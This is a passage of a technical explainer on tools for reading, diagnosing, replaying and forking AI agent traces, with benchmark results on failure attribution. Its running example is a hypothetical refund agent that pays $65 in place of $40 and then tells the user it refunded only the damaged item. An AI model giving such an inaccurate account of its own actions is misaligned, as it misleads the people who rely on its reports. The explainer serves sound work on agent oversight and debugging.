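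The study is much weaker evidence about whether people would make better decisions on their own tasks. The researchers who designed the display also chose the excerpts and wrote the questions. Each question directed participants to something specific, and participants who were asked to locate an error could infer that there was one. No participant had delegated the work or had to decide whether to accept it. The employee in the refund example has to make that decision, and nothing in his run would be shown in red.

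Red nodes are not always the important ones either. In a separate study, eight people used VibeTrace for longer tasks and then for their own work. One asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the result as a web page. He found three red nodes. The first was a search that hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches succeeded. The other two showed that the agent had not produced the web page because it lacked the tool it needed to write files.

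These eight users rated VibeTrace highly, but they did not read whole traces. They typically started from the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant part and looked at the details there. Yan and colleagues conclude that people come to a trace with particular questions and that a viewer should help them find the answers. If the shop's employee wondered how much the customer had received, he could find the $65 quickly this way. But the agent's message gives him no reason to wonder, and neither would a display that highlights slow and failed steps.

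## Finding the failing step in long traces

A developer could read all 13 spans of the refund run in a few minutes, but many traces are far longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, the agent took at least 48 more steps after the one that caused the failure. *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026) reports that the log of a coding session may exceed ten thousand lines. A reader who scrolls through a tree or transcript of that length will probably miss the faulty step.

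Reading a whole trace carefully is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people annotated 170 failed runs, most of them much shorter than 156 steps, and spent 20 to 24 minutes on each run on average. At that rate, a developer would need more than two working days for fifty failed runs.

### Filters, rules and scores

A filter selects spans by their attributes. In a long trace, a developer could find the payment quickly by listing only the calls to `issue_refund`. A filter for errors would find nothing in the refund run, and it may find too many in other runs. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks, Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures, or nearly seven per run, but judged only one in each run to be the critical failure.

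Rules can find mistakes that raise no error, because they compare values from different spans. AgentRx generates such rules automatically. It derives some from the tool descriptions and the company's policy, and others from the user's request and the earlier steps of the run. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. For the refund run, a rule might look like this:

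```
Applies when    the agent calls issue_refund
Must be true    amount = price of the damaged item
Result          violated at span 10
Evidence        amount 65 in span 10, price 40 in span 3
```

AgentRx checks some rules with ordinary code and others with a language model. It then gives the violations and their evidence to a model that acts as a judge. The judge identifies the critical step and assigns it one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output. It may also reject a reported violation or answer "inconclusive". The rule above would catch the wrong refund, but AgentRx would have to generate that rule first.

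Another approach gives every step a score, so that a viewer can sort a long trace by how suspicious each step looks. *RecordRoute*, by Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), learns to score steps from their wording in failed runs that people or software have labelled. It then picks the step with the highest score. This takes little compute, but a score based on one span's text would probably miss the wrong refund, which you can see only by comparing span 10 with span 3.

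A developer with hundreds of failed runs can also group similar ones before reading any. Clustering software does this by comparing the runs' text or sequences of steps. Barke and colleagues' nine causes are a simpler way to group runs. In 39 failed runs of a retail agent, the most common cause was missing information from the user, at 33%. In the Magentic-One runs, it was misread tool output, at 34%. The developer could read a few runs from the largest group and fix that problem first.

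### Failure attribution

Researchers call the task of finding the responsible agent and step failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. A failed run may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps followed correctly from it. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the definition is:

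```
Step t is decisive if   Z(run) = 1
                  and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

Answer = the earliest decisive step, and the agent that took it
```

The two main measures are agent-level accuracy, the share of runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy, the share in which it identifies the exact step.

Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step because a run has fewer agents than steps. In the refund run, a random guess between the main agent and `policy_checker` would be right half the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on Magentic-One runs, named the right agent in 60% of cases and the right step in 7%. Agent-level accuracy is meaningless for a system with only one agent.

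### The cause and the first visible sign

In the refund run, the decisive step is the model call in span 9 rather than the payment in span 10, because that call set the amount to 65. The last chance to prevent the payment came between these two spans. The first sign anyone notices may be an accounting report weeks later, outside the trace.

If `policy_checker` had told the main agent to refund the whole order, the decisive step under LongRCA Bench's rules would instead be that instruction in span 8, because it already contained the error and the main agent only followed it.

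In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no return, and about 16 for the first external sign of trouble. A developer who starts from the first visible error will therefore often have to work backwards. The runs used models from 2025, and "no return" means only that the agent never recovered, since nobody tested whether it could have.

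Benchmarks also differ in which step they count as correct, so two methods can name different steps and each be right by its own definition. AgentRx looks for the first failure from which the agents do not recover. Barke and colleagues describe a run in which one step failed, but the agents got past it by handing the work to a different agent. The earlier dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues labels that step as the cause of the failure, although the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

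### The Who&When dataset

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. In most of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts together spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

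In 2025, the researchers tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the decisive step. It could read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the trace contained the mistake. These are averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
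| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole trace helped GPT-4o compare the agents, but the model picked the exact step less accurately than chance. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had step-level accuracy close to zero. The reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better.

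The methods were more useful for a whole collection of runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly identified which agent was responsible for the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

### Results from 2026

Newer methods name the right step in up to about half of the Who&When runs. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, and Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, both compared their methods with a single reading of the whole trace by the same model:

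| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| AgentRx | GLM-5.2 | 59.8% | 38.6% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Whole trace at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

Most of the progress since 2025 has come from organising the trace before asking a model to find the failing step. Better models account for some of it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found the right step in only 3% of the Magentic-One runs when it read the whole trace at once.

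DeFA first has a model link each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their errors backwards and forwards along these links, and chooses the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. They retrieved a ranking in step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in step 16, and answered five instead of six in step 19. DeFA correctly named step 16, where the agent had the right table but misread it.

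CoLFA starts from the final result and works backwards, following handoffs between agents and distinctive values that appear in more than one step. It gives the model the full records of the steps it finds and a brief overview of the rest. It was more accurate than a single reading of the whole trace and used slightly fewer tokens. Luo and colleagues cite several other papers, including one on a system called CodeTracer, for the point that how a trace is organised affects how well a model can check it.

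Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improved step-level accuracy by an average of 75% over earlier work. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, AgentRx was more than twice as accurate as a single reading but much less accurate than DeFA. The comparison is somewhat unfair because AgentRx looks for the first unrecoverable failure, which is not always the step that Who&When treats as the correct answer.

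AgenTracer is a smaller model trained for failure attribution. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers started from the open model Qwen3-8B and trained it on about 2,500 failed runs with the faulty step marked. Seyedghorban and colleagues report that the developers obtained such runs partly by replaying runs with changes and partly by inserting errors at known steps. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that reached a step-level accuracy of 46.0% on the algorithm-generated part of Who&When and 29.1% on the Magentic-One part. It reports that AgenTracer scored 8.7 and 5.2 points lower, or about 37% and 24%.

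Results are much worse on long traces. On LongRCA Bench, Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It identified the right agent in 51.1%, but always guessing the agent most often at fault in each type of task would have been right in 40.3%. CoLFA's best exact-step result was almost the same, at 23.6%.

People also disagree about which step failed in a long trace. Two annotators labelling the same LongRCA run chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements and removed unclear runs, but some of the remaining labels are probably debatable. As is usual for this kind of dataset, the annotators judged from the record, without correcting the step and rerunning the agent to see if it would succeed.

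### Scores on inserted errors

Researchers can avoid these disagreements by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its developers inserted an error at a chosen step in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the faulty step in advance.

Scores on such runs can be very high. Duan and colleagues report that RecordRoute identified the exact failing step in 90.9% of the text runs in Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% of cases in TraceElephant, a set of failures that agents produced on their own.

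In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that inserted errors can leave clues to their location, which is one likely reason for such gaps. In one of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs scored almost perfectly. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

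A developer choosing a diagnosis tool should therefore give more weight to its results on natural failures, because her own agent's mistakes will not come with such clues.

### Preparing a trace for a model

The View-oriented Conversation Compiler (VCC), by Zhang and Agrawala, turns the raw log of a coding agent into three versions for a model or a person to read. It divides the log into blocks such as user messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and numbers the lines. The full view contains the text of every block. The UI view shows the conversation roughly as the user saw it, with each tool call reduced to one line. The adaptive view shows only the blocks that match a search.

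Because VCC numbers the lines before it creates the views, a line number in any view leads to the right place in the full view. For the refund run, the shorter views might contain these lines:

```
UI view
  * issue_refund (log.txt:61-64)

Adaptive view, search for "40" or "65"
  (log.txt:17-20) [tool_result]   18: damaged item: 40
  (log.txt:61-64) [tool_call]     63: amount: 65
```

The labels make the search results easier to interpret by showing that 40 came from a tool and that 65 was the agent's own request. But the UI view omits the amount, and, as with Langfuse's log view, a reader has to know what to search for.

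Zhang and Agrawala tested VCC on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. One model attempted 90 practice tasks twice, and another read each trace and wrote down lessons in a file. The first model then used the file on new tasks. The only difference between the two conditions was whether the reading model received the raw log or VCC's UI and full views:

| Model doing the tasks | Tasks passed, raw log | Tasks passed, VCC | Tokens per trace, raw log | Tokens per trace, VCC |
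|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9% | 94.0% | 124,000 | 43,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 92.9% | 115,000 | 49,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 75.6% | 131,000 | 71,000 |

These pass rates are for a test of 168 tasks. On a harder test of 416 tasks, the gains were between 1.2 and 3.3 points. The saving in tokens is large and consistent, but the evidence for better lessons is weaker, since the gain for Opus on the smaller test is two tasks. The experiment also didn't measure whether VCC helps a model name the faulty step.

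VCC discards some records, including errors from the model provider's interface, before it creates the full view, which Zhang and Agrawala call lossless. A developer who suspects a connection problem would still need the raw log.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

Duan and colleagues point out that a wrong diagnosis can send a developer to the wrong part of the system. A fluent explanation could make such a diagnosis persuasive. If a model identified span 10 as the cause of the wrong refund, the developer might search the payment code for a fault that isn't there. If it identified `policy_checker` as the cause, she might rewrite the sub-agent's instructions, and the main agent could repeat its mistake.

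High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee better repairs. Luo and colleagues say they have not tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA identifies would make the runs succeed. Deng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that diagnoses can help. They fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, and accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 points. But software used those diagnoses, so the result doesn't show how a person would respond to a wrong one.

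Pointers to the original spans make a diagnosis easier to check. For the refund run, a useful one might look like this:

```
Finding     The agent refunded the whole order, not just the damaged item.
Cause       span 9    requests issue_refund with amount 65
Evidence    span 2    "Refund the damaged item in order 1042..."
            span 3    damaged item $40, undamaged item $25
            span 10   pays $65
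```

The developer can open these four spans and confirm the finding in under a minute. If the diagnosis had been that `policy_checker` caused the failure, a pointer to span 8 would let her read the sub-agent's reply and reject the claim if the reply contained nothing about a full refund.

Pointers also help when the diagnosis is only slightly wrong. In the 2025 tests on Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o rarely identified the exact step when it was given the whole trace, but it came within five steps in 43% of cases. A developer is therefore much more likely to find the mistake if she also reads the steps around the one it identified. The diagnosis can still mislead her if its quotes are accurate but omit the span that matters.

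These methods are harder to apply to the employee's problem because the tests begin with runs that have already failed. A tool that always names a faulty step would name one even in a correct run, so he would need a tool that can report no fault. The tool would also have to compare the run with his request.

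## Replaying a recorded run

A developer who suspects span 9 may want to go through the refund run again. Many tools offer "replay" for this, but the word covers very different operations:

| Operation | What runs | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing; the viewer shows the recorded steps in order | The developer reads that the agent paid $65 |
| Recorded re-execution | The agent's code, which receives stored model replies and tool results | The code requests the payment again and receives the stored "ok" |
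| Fork | The agent, live, from an earlier checkpoint | The agent might pay the customer again |

A product's labels may not make clear which kind of replay it offers. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes, three of which re-execute nothing (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). One of these three, called "exact", only reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition. *Good to Go* (2026) uses "deterministic replay" to mean that its software repeats recorded tool calls live, with current values but without the model. This saves money on a routine task, but in the refund run it would refund the customer a second time.

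### Playback

Cloudflare and Sentry both let readers play back whole conversations. Cloudflare's Session replay shows messages, reasoning, tool calls and sub-agent activity across several turns, while its waterfall covers one turn at a time. Sentry's *Agent Tracing* describes a view called Conversations, a "chat-like replay" built from spans. A reader can click a message to open the model call and tool calls behind it. The view also joins traces that share a conversation identifier, so it would include any follow-up question from the employee.

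Sentry says this view shows the history "as the user experienced it", but it also includes the tool calls, which the shop's employee never saw.

Playback can't show data that wasn't recorded, such as tool arguments that the shop chose not to store. Cloudflare's Session replay also doesn't display images, so a reader couldn't see a photo of the damaged item even if the customer had sent one. Because the agent's code isn't running, a developer can't pause it to inspect a variable that the instrumentation didn't record.

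### Recorded re-execution

Programmers have long used record and replay to debug ordinary software. Most code does the same thing every time if it receives the same inputs, so a tool can reproduce a run by recording whatever came from outside. For an agent, that means model replies, tool results, clock readings and random values. The method works like this:

```
While recording, for each outside call:
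    make the call
    append its name, arguments and result to the log
    return the result to the agent

While replaying, for each outside call:
    take the next entry from the log
    if there is none, or its name or arguments differ:  stop
    return the stored result, without making the call

When the agent finishes:
    if entries remain in the log:  report a mismatch
```

Suppose the shop's code attaches the time and a random reference number to each refund. The log would then contain these entries around the payment:

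```
model call 3     prompt of 5 messages       ->  issue_refund, amount 65
clock                                       ->  10:15:14
random number                               ->  7291
issue_refund     order 1042, amount 65,
                 time 10:15:14, ref 7291    ->  ok
```

To replay the run, the developer starts the agent's code with the original request. The code assembles the first prompt. The replay software compares it with the log and returns the stored reply, which requests `get_order`. The run continues this way until the third model call returns the stored request for a refund of 65. The code then calls `issue_refund` with that amount. The replay software finds the matching entry and returns "ok" without running the tool, so no money moves. The customer doesn't get a second email either.

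The log also has to include the clock reading and the random number. If the code generated a new reference number during the replay, the arguments of `issue_refund` would no longer match the recorded ones, and the replay would stop just before the payment.

The developer can repeat this as often as she likes without paying for model calls. She can pause the code before the third model call to check that the prompt contains both prices, and pause it again afterwards to check that the code didn't alter the amount. If both checks pass, the mistake was in the model's reply. She can't learn from re-execution why the model chose 65, because that reply comes from the log.

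In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) found that recording took a median of 23 microseconds per call and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. With a small model on a laptop, model calls averaged 3,136 milliseconds with recording and 3,045 without, a difference well within the normal variation between calls. They also replayed six recorded failures 20 times each, including one in which an agent had used the order number as the refund amount, and every replay matched the recording. But these runs were about as easy to replay as a run can be, because each had only three steps, a simulated model, and no loops, retries or sub-agents.

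Re-execution that takes every result from the log can't test a repair to a tool, because the tool's new code never runs. If the developer changed `issue_refund` to reject any amount above the damaged item's price, the replay would still return "ok". In all six of Chawla and Koul's cases, a test of this kind failed both the faulty tool and the repaired one. Chronicle can therefore run chosen calls live and take the rest from the log. For a tool that moves money, Chawla and Koul recommend running the call in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it has no real consequences.

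### Recovering from a crash

Durable workflow engines use much the same method to finish a run after a crash. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes one of them, Temporal, which saves every step in an append-only event history. Developers have to write workflow code that makes the same calls in the same order whenever it receives the same results.

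Suppose the shop's server fails just after the engine saves the "ok" from `issue_refund`. The engine restarts the code from the beginning, perhaps on another machine, and returns the saved result of each completed call. When it reaches the end of the history, it lets the next call go out live. The agent then sends the email and finishes the task, and the customer receives only one refund. A debugging replay would never make that live call.

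A crash after the payment but before the engine saves the result is harder to handle. The engine has no record that the payment went through, so a second attempt could pay another $65. An idempotency key reduces this risk. It is a unique identifier that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request and pay only once. The reference number 7291 could serve as the key if the engine saves it before the payment and sends it again with the second attempt.

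These keys don't remove every duplicate. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) cites a study called LIMBO, in which the keys reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. LIMBO also proves that checking whether an action has already happened can't guarantee that it happens exactly once, unless there is a limit on how long a request can take. If the engine checks with the provider while the first refund payment is still on its way, it may find no refund. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside systems should confirm when an action has taken lasting effect, not just that they have accepted the request.

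### What breaks re-execution

For a developer trying to fix something, the most common obstacle to replay is a change to the code or the prompts. If she adds "Never refund undamaged items" to the agent's instructions, the first prompt no longer matches the log, and a strict replay stops there. Software that compared only call names would continue and return the old request for 65. She might then conclude that her new instruction had failed, although it was never sent to a model.

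Durable engines have the same problem when a company updates its code before a run finishes. A change that affects only later steps may be harmless. If the new code makes the recorded calls in a different order, the engine reports an error unless the developer has marked which version each run should use.

Parallel calls can also disrupt a replay. Suppose the agent looks up orders 1042 and 1043 at the same time. The calls may arrive in a different sequence during replay than during recording, so a strict comparison would stop at a harmless difference. Chronicle identifies each call by its name and its position among calls with that name, so it detects a missing or extra call but not two calls that have swapped places. It doesn't yet support parallel tool calls.

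Missing contents are a more serious problem for re-execution than for playback, because the replay software has no reply to return. For example, NovaFabric can't replay tool results that it saved only as hashes.

The software also has to intercept every outside call, because any call it misses will run live. In an earlier paper, also called *NovaFabric* (September 2026), Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten recorded runs. None of them contacted a model, but only two finished within 300 seconds. The other eight were waiting for real network connections, because that version of the software replayed the model's replies but let the tool calls run live. Its reports still listed the tool calls as served from the record. In a run like the refund, a live tool call could pay the customer again.

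Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since changed the software. According to his October report, it now returns stored results for MCP tools and some other tools that the developer has declared. By default, it also ends with an error if a call has no stored response or a stored response goes unused. But it reports unexpected network connections rather than blocking them, and he hasn't repeated the ten-run test. Replaying a run is therefore safer on a machine that has no network access or payment credentials.

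### State that nobody recorded

In research, replay often means running the tools again in a simulated environment, which rebuilds the database as well as the conversation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats every recorded action this way and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. This check is important because the environment may depend on something the recording left out.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from restored copies with a fixed series of actions and no model. Each snapshot omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers. The copies of a given state all started from the same seed, the number that determines the sequence, and they agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from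 the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Restoring the position as well made every copy match the original run.

Two replays can contain the same error, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either one is faithful. Comparing outcomes wouldn't have helped, because the final score was the same in every case.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested replay on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They executed the code that the agent had written, in one condition setting the random seed once at the start and in the other resetting it before every step. They counted a run as reproduced only if two fresh attempts both matched the original:

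| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and final verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and final verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Final verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the seed set once, most mismatches were in the expiry times of login tokens, and nearly all of those runs still ended with the right data. In four other runs, the output and the verdict matched but the database didn't.

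Even a match on all three counts can hide a difference. Liu and Lu made the same password reset request in two reconstructions of one run, both of which had passed every check. Both returned the same response but stored different data, because their random number generators were in different states. The difference disappeared when they aligned the generators.

These rates may not carry over to other systems, because the runs came from one old version of AppWorld and a 2024 model. Liu and Lu also don't know how the original software handled random numbers. Resetting the seed before each step reproduced more runs, but the original software may not have done this.

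### Calling the model again

Sending the agent the same request again does not reliably reproduce a recorded run, because the model may reply differently. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply, but in practice the replies sometimes differ.

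The reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

```
(1 + 10^16) - 10^16  =  0      the 1 disappears in rounding
1 + (10^16 - 10^16)  =  1
```

The differences inside a model are much smaller. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why they can vary between identical requests. A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on the batch. A reply can therefore depend on who else is using the service. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes after that then follows from a different text.

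Such changes are uncommon for any single token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds differed at only a small number of token positions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of GPU and found that they hardly varied when they were close to 0 or 1, but varied significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. The refund agent's reply would therefore be most likely to change if the model had given 40 and 65 similar probabilities.

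The effect can still be large enough to matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared models' accuracy at temperature zero under 12 runtime configurations. According to the summary in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the batch size, the number and type of processors, and the numerical format all changed both the models' text and their accuracy.

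Exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed, repeated its output exactly. Providers can also use calculation methods that give the same result in any batch. Some serving software has begun to include these methods, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that they have drawbacks. A developer who rents a model depends on the provider to use them, and some current models don't let her set the temperature.

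Small chances of a change add up over a long run. As an illustration, suppose that each model call independently repeats with probability 0.98:

```
  7 model calls (the refund run)    0.98^7    =  about 87%
 50 model calls                     0.98^50   =  about 36%
200 model calls                     0.98^200  =  about  2%
```

A developer who reruns a long task shouldn't expect the same run, although real calls aren't equally reliable and a reply with different wording may lead to the same action.

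The tools may also return something new. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay with fixed responses or a frozen environment. In a live rerun of the refund, `get_order` might now show that the customer has already received $65. If the agent then refunded nothing, or $40, the developer would learn little about the first run and couldn't conclude that the fault was gone. To find out how often the agent makes the mistake, she could run the task a hundred times in a sandbox and count the wrong refunds.

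### What a replay proves

Playback shows only what is in the record, so if a crash destroyed a span or someone edited one, it shows the incomplete or altered record, with nothing to compare it against.

Re-execution checks whether the agent's code produces the recorded steps when it receives the recorded replies and results, so it can expose some edits. Suppose someone at the shop changed the amount in the log entry for `issue_refund` from 65 to 40 but left the model's reply alone. The replay would stop at that step because the code's call would have 65 where the log has 40. If they also changed every other copy of the amount, including those in later prompts, the replay would run to the end.

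It doesn't show that the recorded inputs were true, because a false "ok" from `issue_refund` would come back unchanged in every replay.

A successful replay also doesn't show that the agent did the task correctly. The refund run could replay perfectly and still request the wrong amount, $65, every time. Consistent decisions across live runs don't guarantee accuracy either. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites *Replayable Financial Agents*, which found no detectable correlation across thousands of runs between how consistently agents decided and how often they were right.

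Playback would therefore help the employee more than re-execution, because it could at least show him the amounts. A message that the run had "replayed successfully" might even mislead him into thinking the refund was correct.

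## Re-running from an earlier step with a change

A developer can fork a run by returning the agent to an earlier point, changing something and letting it continue live. Unlike recorded re-execution, this can show how the agent would have behaved with different instructions.

### How a fork works

1. The developer chooses a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the agent from which it can continue.
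2. The software restores the messages up to that point, along with the agent's settings and any values its code had stored.
3. She edits a message, a tool result or the agent's instructions.
4. The agent continues from there with new model calls and real tool calls.
5. The viewer displays the new branch beside the old one.

Suppose she forks the refund run just before `issue_refund` and changes the amount in the model's request from 65 to 40:

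```
      Original run                        Fork
1-8   request, prices, refund rules       (shared)
 9    model requests refund of 65         edited: refund of 40
10    issue_refund pays $65               issue_refund pays $40
12    send_email                          send_email
13    "I refunded the damaged item."
```

The new branch is right, but the customer still has the original $65. If the fork uses the live payment system, it pays another $40, for a total of $105, and sends a second email. To prevent the double payment, the developer can run the fork in a sandbox or reverse the original payment first. If she uses a sandbox, the shop still has to recover the extra $25 separately, because a fork doesn't undo the original run.

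If the fork reuses the original reference number, 7291, the payment provider may treat the request as a repeat and return "ok" without paying the $40, so the branch would look right even though the payment never happened.

Some frameworks support forking directly. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that LangGraph provides checkpoints, interrupts that pause a run, and "time-travel" branching from an earlier point. Ma and colleagues had to add similar functions to AG2, a version of the AutoGen framework, which took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. After each agent's turn, their code saves the conversation and tool outputs, each agent's role, prompts and tools, and the model's name and settings. The published Who&When logs contain only messages, which are not enough to fork a run, so they had to run those tasks again to collect failures that they could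 fork.

### Restoring files, browsers and databases

The AG2 agents solved maths problems, so there was nothing outside the conversation to restore. Most agents also change things elsewhere:

| Outside state | What the software can restore | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the agent's folder from that moment | Programs that were running |
| Browser | The page's address and scroll position | The page's scripts and the website's own data |
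| Database | A snapshot, or a fresh copy with the earlier changes repeated | Records held by other companies |
| Payments and emails | Nothing, except in a simulation | Money and messages already sent |

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, used a "good enough" restoration in AGDebugger, their debugger for teams of agents. For an agent that browses the web, it saves only the address and the position on the page. They expect the agent to look at the page again before it continues, so a close match is usually sufficient. But if the website has changed, the fork will start from a different situation.

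The restored messages also have to agree with the restored data. Suppose the developer forks the refund run after the payment and rewrites the history to say the agent paid $40, while the database still records $65. If the agent then looks up the order, it will find a contradiction that could not have arisen in a real run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend forking before the error changed anything, or editing the history and the data together.

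### AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues first interviewed five developers at Microsoft who built multi-agent systems. The developers saved all the agents' messages in a text file and read it afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the run and wait for the error to recur, which it sometimes didn't. They wanted to freeze a run at the critical point and try fixes there.

AGDebugger displays the messages the agents have exchanged and a queue of those not yet delivered. A developer can pause the team, deliver messages one at a time, or send a new message to one agent or all of them. The tool saves every agent's state before each delivery, so the developer can reset the team to any earlier message, with or without editing it. Each reset creates a fork. An overview shows each fork as a column of coloured blocks, one per message, and fades the part it shares with the previous run to show where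 the two separate.

The researchers tested AGDebugger on two questions that the Magentic-One agents had answered incorrectly, in runs of 71 and 90 messages. First, six people with experience of language models looked for the errors. Each had 15 minutes for one run with the full version and 15 minutes for the other with a version that had no resets or overview. They described the errors equally well with both. With the full version, they typically read for about ten minutes before making an edit. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit and reset messages.

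Eight other people then had 30 minutes each to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. The researchers told them which errors the first group had found. One of the questions was how many at-bats (turns at batting) the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The participants made 24 edits:

| Type of edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks, then report the at-bats in the first row |
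| Simpler instructions | 5 | Find only the player with the most walks |
| A different plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

Only two of the eight participants got the agents to produce the correct answer. Participants still rated resetting and editing 4.9 out of 5 on average, and said the feature helped them understand the agents. The ratings suggest developers want this feature, but the study provides little evidence that it helps them repair a run. The second part of the study had no comparison group, and all the participants worked at the company that built the tool.

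Participants often didn't know what an agent could do. Some told the web agent to visit three sites before replying, although it could take only one action per instruction. Nobody changed an agent's settings, apparently because they were afraid of breaking it.

They also found it hard to tell whether an edit had worked. Its effect might not appear until several messages later, and a model's replies vary even without an edit. After several attempts, one participant used capital letters to demand a list of cities instead of a summary of the whole page. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit has less influence because the model still reads all the earlier, unedited messages.

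### DoVer

DoVer adapts AGDebugger to test suspected causes of failure automatically. Ma and colleagues developed it after reviewing 29 of the Who&When runs and finding the labelled cause uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes. DoVer checks whether changing a suspected step repairs the run, which doesn't require agreement on a single faulty step.

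A language model first divides the failed run into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan. It names a suspected step in each attempt and writes a replacement for the plan or for an instruction to one of the agents. DoVer restores the state before that step, inserts the replacement and lets the agents continue, three times for each edit. It then sorts the results by these rules:

```
Validated              at least 2 of 3 reruns succeed
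Partially validated    fewer succeed, but at least 2 follow the edit
                       and make over 20% more progress
Refuted                at least 2 follow the edit, without that progress
Inconclusive           anything else
```

A model measures progress by checking how many of up to five milestones the agents reached. Ma and colleagues used three sets of failed Magentic-One runs and a set of maths problems for the AG2 agents:

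| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful reruns | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
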